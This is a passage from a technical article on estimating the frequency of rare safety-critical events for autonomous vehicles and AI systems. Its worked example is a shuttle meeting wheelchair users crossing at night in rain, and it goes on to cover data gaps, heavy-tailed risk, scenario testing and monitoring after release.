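Leaving out a whole part of the recordings, such as one season, is more informative. Suppose 7,500 of the encounters come from spring to autumn, and 90 kinds appear only once among them. The estimate is again 1.2%, so about 30 of the 2,500 winter encounters should be of new kinds. If 150 are, the estimate fails for winter. The analyst should then repeat the test, this time leaving out 2,500 encounters drawn at random from the whole year. If about 30 of those are of new kinds, the formula and the category scheme work, and the difference is due to the season.

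Engineers can test novelty detectors, which warn that an input is unlike the training data, in much the same way. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes holding back some known novelties, training the detector with different numbers of the others, and extrapolating the resulting error rates. The extrapolation is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, and the report says nobody can test this before deployment.

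### Changing the choices

The last check is to repeat the calculation with other defensible choices. For the shuttle, before the correction for rain:

| Change | Crossings in 10,000 hours | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 0.0082 |
| Rain must exceed 1 mm an hour instead of 0.5 | 9 | 0.0009 |
| Mobility scooters count (six more flagged matches, one more unflagged) | 147 | 0.0147 |
| No clip has a weight above 20 | 43 | 0.0043 |
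| Rain deters wheelchair users equally by day and by night | 97 | 0.0097 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 16. The second row is so low because nine matches remain and, in this example, they don't include the unflagged clip, which shows rain of 0.9 mm an hour. If it had shown 1.1 mm, it would have stayed in and the total would have been 68. When a result depends this much on one clip, an analyst should label more unflagged clips before debating definitions.

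Each new description needs its own failure rate, so the product of frequency and failure rate is the better comparison for the rows on heavier rain and scooters. If the detector does much worse in heavier rain, the frequency of failures may hardly change. The table leaves out 0.032, the result of multiplying the separate frequencies, because the recordings show that night and rain aren't independent.

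The density model needs the same treatment. Suppose a kernel density estimate puts 3% of crossings too close for the shuttle to stop, and a normalizing flow puts 0.5% there. Such crossings would happen once in 4,000 hours under the first model and once in 24,000 under the second. An outcome that neither model was fitted to can help choose between them. For example, *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that simulations with its model of rare driving behavior gave crash rates consistent with real crash statistics. Such agreement isn't conclusive, because errors for different kinds of crash can cancel out in the total.

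Averaging helps when results differ because of random draws. Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would often trigger a behavior, and averaging over many random evaluation sets improved their forecasts by a factor of two. Averaging a kernel density estimate with a flow model is harder to justify, because one of them may be wrong.

### What no calculation on the same data can repair

An estimate can pass all three checks and still be wrong because the recordings are missing something, most obviously events that the sensors or labels can't register. Suppose that, besides the 82 crossings, another 41 took place on streets so dark that neither the detector nor the annotators could see the person. Exposure would rise by only half. But if the detector misses one in 100 of the visible people and all of the invisible ones, the expected number of misses in 10,000 hours rises from 0.8 to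 about 42. Thermal cameras on a few shuttles could reveal the problem, but more work on the existing video couldn't.

Safety drivers also hide outcomes when they take over. If the driver braked in six of the 24 crossings and the shuttle handled the other 18, the shuttle's failure rate without the driver could be anything from zero to 25% across the 24. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but they have to assume how the person in the road would have moved. Takeovers are frequent enough for this to matter. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives a rate of about one takeover per 50,000 miles for Californian test vehicles, and about one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers. If just one takeover in 2,000 prevented a fatal crash, then without safety drivers those cases alone would have brought the vehicles' fatal crash rate up to the human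 rate.

Conditions also change after the recording stops, for example when a new clinic opens or roadworks send pedestrians into the road. The system itself can change how people behave. If people learn that the shuttle always stops for them, they may step out closer to it, and the recorded distances will then be too long. Similarly, OpenAI warns that people may use a more capable language model differently. Its replay experiment found only a modest effect, but it compared two successive models. The method also replays only a single response, so it can't show how a user would have reacted.

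Deliberate attacks have no stable frequency. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a detector chooses the time and place, so an absence of stickers in past recordings is poor evidence that there will be none next year. *SCARCE* (2026) states the risk of a language model breaking its safety policy for a given fraction of adversarial users. If an attacker succeeds once in 1,000 turns of conversation, the overall rate is one in 10 million turns when one turn in 10,000 is an attack, and one in 100,000 turns when one turn in 100 is an attack. Logs can't establish what that fraction will be in the future, because one published attack could quickly multiply it. It is better to report the success rate per attempt and keep attacks out of the exposure estimate.

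A gap in the data is hardest to notice when every piece of evidence shares it. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Suppose the shuttle's data had the same gap. The detector would miss people in yellow raincoats, but it would pass its test because the test set would contain none. The exposure estimate for yellow raincoats would be zero, and a scenario generator trained on the same clips would hardly ever produce one. A reviewer might take the agreement among these results for confirmation.

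The National Academies' report recommends that a separate team set its own data requirements and collect its own data for verification. This helps only if the team uses different sources from those that supplied the training data. Crash records are one such source, and *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses them to guide its simulated traffic. However, crash records are also a selected sample.

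### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, see rarity itself as the main obstacle. They argue that dangerous events are so rare, among so many possible circumstances, that most data contain very little information about them. A network learns by averaging, over many examples, the parameter changes that would improve its performance on each one. Their mathematical result assumes that ordinary clips contribute only noise to this average, and that contributions are about the same size in ordinary and safety-critical clips. If a fraction ρ of clips are safety-critical, setting the contributions of the ordinary clips to zero leaves the average correct and divides its variance by at least 1/ρ. The shuttle's 82 crossings make up one in 44,000 recorded clips, so noise from the other clips could make the variance 44,000 times larger.

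Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. The variance is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the frequency, and so is the number of hours needed for counting. Removing the noise also doesn't add crossings to learn from.

Having many variables makes the problem worse. Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can become very inefficient for complex scenes, so many tests cover only short episodes with few road users. They suggest collecting or generating more rare events and making dangerous events rarer, for instance with roadside sensors. They also suggest building models that reason better from limited experience, and point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) instead concentrates the rare events in the training data in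 stages, but tests this only on a simulated lunar lander and a walking robot.

### Heavy-tailed surprises

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is more concerned with how many kinds of rare event there are. He compares them to lottery prizes. A million Powerball tickets would probably not include a grand prize winner, because the odds are one in 292 million, but that prize matters most to buyers. Traffic may have a vast number of kinds of rare event, each unlikely to be in the data, whose combined risk is too large to ignore. Some are new combinations of familiar things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is waiting to cross, but a worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole may be about to turn it to "slow".

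In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. To see why, suppose the shuttles meet a dangerous surprise once in 100 hours, and the fleet drives 500,000 hours in its first year:

| | 10 kinds, each once in 1,000 hours | 100,000 kinds, each once in 10 million hours |
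|---|---|---|
| Expected surprises in the year | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Kinds that appear at least once | 10 | About 4,900 |
| Rate left after fixing all of these | None | 95% of the original |

Liu and Feng reply that the shape of the distribution isn't essential, because rarity causes the difficulty whether or not the tail is long. They are right about learning any one kind of event. But both columns of the table have the same total rate, and only the number of kinds of event determines whether fixing failures one by one will work.

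An operator can also test Koopman's claim by logging its surprises and checking which column is closer to the truth, although the answer depends on how finely it sorts them into kinds. In the right-hand column, about 95% of the year's surprises would be of kinds seen only once, and the Good–Turing estimate would indicate that nearly all the risk was still to come. The estimate would be zero in the left-hand column. One fix may also deal with many kinds at once, and Koopman wrote in 2018 that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help.

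### Ranking vehicles without frequencies

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, propose a method that does not use how often traffic situations occur. They describe traffic by at most three lanes and the six nearest road users, and set limits on speeds, gaps and accelerations. They then draw combinations evenly within these limits, so that dangerous ones are no longer rare in the sample. They simulate each combination and report the share in which the time to collision falls to a threshold such as one second.

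Zhou and colleagues use this share to rank vehicles, and they state that it isn't a crash rate. Two vehicles' crash rates differ only because of scenarios in which one vehicle gets into danger and the other doesn't. If all those scenarios are about equally probable, ranking vehicles by the volume of their dangerous scenarios gives the same order as ranking them by the probability of those scenarios. Zhou and colleagues argue that this condition roughly holds for highly automated vehicles, whose remaining failures are mostly rare borderline cases.

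Rare cases may not be equally rare, though. Suppose vehicle A gets into danger only in a region that makes up 1% of the volume and contains one in 1,000 real scenarios, while vehicle B gets into danger only in a region that makes up 3% of the volume and contains one in 100,000. The volume method ranks A as safer, but on the road A gets into danger 100 times as often as B. The volume also depends, as a density does, on whether the scale is speed or braking distance.

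Zhou and colleagues ranked the cruise controls of six production cars, using simple models fitted to field data. The best-ranked car had the shortest target gap, 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 to 2.4 seconds for the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it ranked best because it responds strongly to differences in speed, which enter directly into the time to collision. The Chalmers researchers found time to collision a poor guide to real collisions, so the ranking may partly reflect the choice of measure. The method is useful for finding weaknesses when nobody has frequency data, but it can't estimate exposure.

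### A model of residual risk

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, arguing that tests of chosen scenarios can't support any claim about safety without frequencies. They define residual risk as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real use. This is again a sum of frequencies times failure rates, so covering every category once doesn't determine it.

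They also model what testing achieves. Suppose a system has one fault, which causes failure with probability q per real scenario, and engineers fix it if a test reveals it. The expected residual risk is then

- after t random scenarios from real use: q × (1 − q)ᵗ
- after tᵢ chosen tests in each category i: q × product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where dᵢ is the chance that one test in category i reveals the fault. For example, let the fault affect one in 50 scenarios in a single category, and compare 10,000 random scenarios with 100 tests in each of 100 categories. The chosen tests find the fault 87% of the time. If the category makes up one in 10,000 real scenarios, the random ones find it only 2% of the time. If it makes up one in 10, they find it almost certainly. Neither approach is always better. Chosen tests may also find many faults that hardly affect the residual risk. In a study of large IBM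 systems that the paper cites, over 60% of faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a check on simulators. In their invented example, near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 58 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.9%). They accept the simulator because they are 95% confident that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. A further 50,000 simulated runs then give a rate of 2.83%, with an interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval covers only the simulator's rate. Because the check tolerates a difference of up to 2 points, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range, from 1.8% to 5.0%. As the paper acknowledges, a small road sample will usually contain none of the rarer failures, so a simulator that also underestimates them may pass the check.

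### Monitoring after release

Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the comparison as road data accumulate after release. This works quickly for exposure. A fleet of 100 shuttles drives about 42,000 hours a month and should meet about 340 wheelchair users crossing at night in rain if the rate is 0.0082 per hour. The 95% interval for the rate gives a range of about 100 to 1,460. A month of service would narrow the estimate far more than the original recordings could, provided that people review a random sample of clips as well as those the detector flags.

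Failure rates take longer to test. The strict target for the shuttle would need 30 million hours, and the evidence consists of failures in service. Rarer events also appear only as fleets grow, a point that Squair (2018) credits to Koopman in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*.

The National Academies' report calls for operators to continually detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. Koopman doubts that retraining always works, and cites a 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's vehicles learn to stop for school buses. He considers remote assistants more important. These are people a vehicle can contact when it is uncertain, but they can help only if the vehicle detects that it needs help and they have time to understand the scene.

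### What a reviewer should find in a report

A frequency is hard to use or check without a record of how the analyst obtained it. OpenAI's paper on simulated deployment is a good example. It gives the dates (August 2025 to March 2026) and the number of conversations (about 1.3 million), and it lists what the researchers left out, including temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A report on the shuttle should contain at least the following:

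| Item | Entry for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Unit | Crossings per hour of service, each counted once |
| Population | 10,000 hours on the planned routes; all 60,000 flagged clips and one in 59 of the others |
| Dates | January to December 2025, with forecasts tested on 300 hours from spring 2026 |
| Matching rule | Wheelchair user starting to cross within 30 meters ahead; light below 10 lux; rain above 0.5 mm an hour; mobility scooters excluded |
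| Matches | 24, of which one supplies 59 of the 82 weighted crossings |
| Estimate and 95% interval | 0.0115 per hour after the correction for rain (0.0034 to 0.049) |
| Range under other choices | 0.0013 to 0.021 per hour, also corrected for rain |
| Assumptions | Crossings are independent; rain falls 7% of the time, in the same proportion at night; the video shows everyone who crosses; routes and behavior don't change |
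| Failed checks | Both forecasts involving rain; the estimate of unseen kinds in winter |
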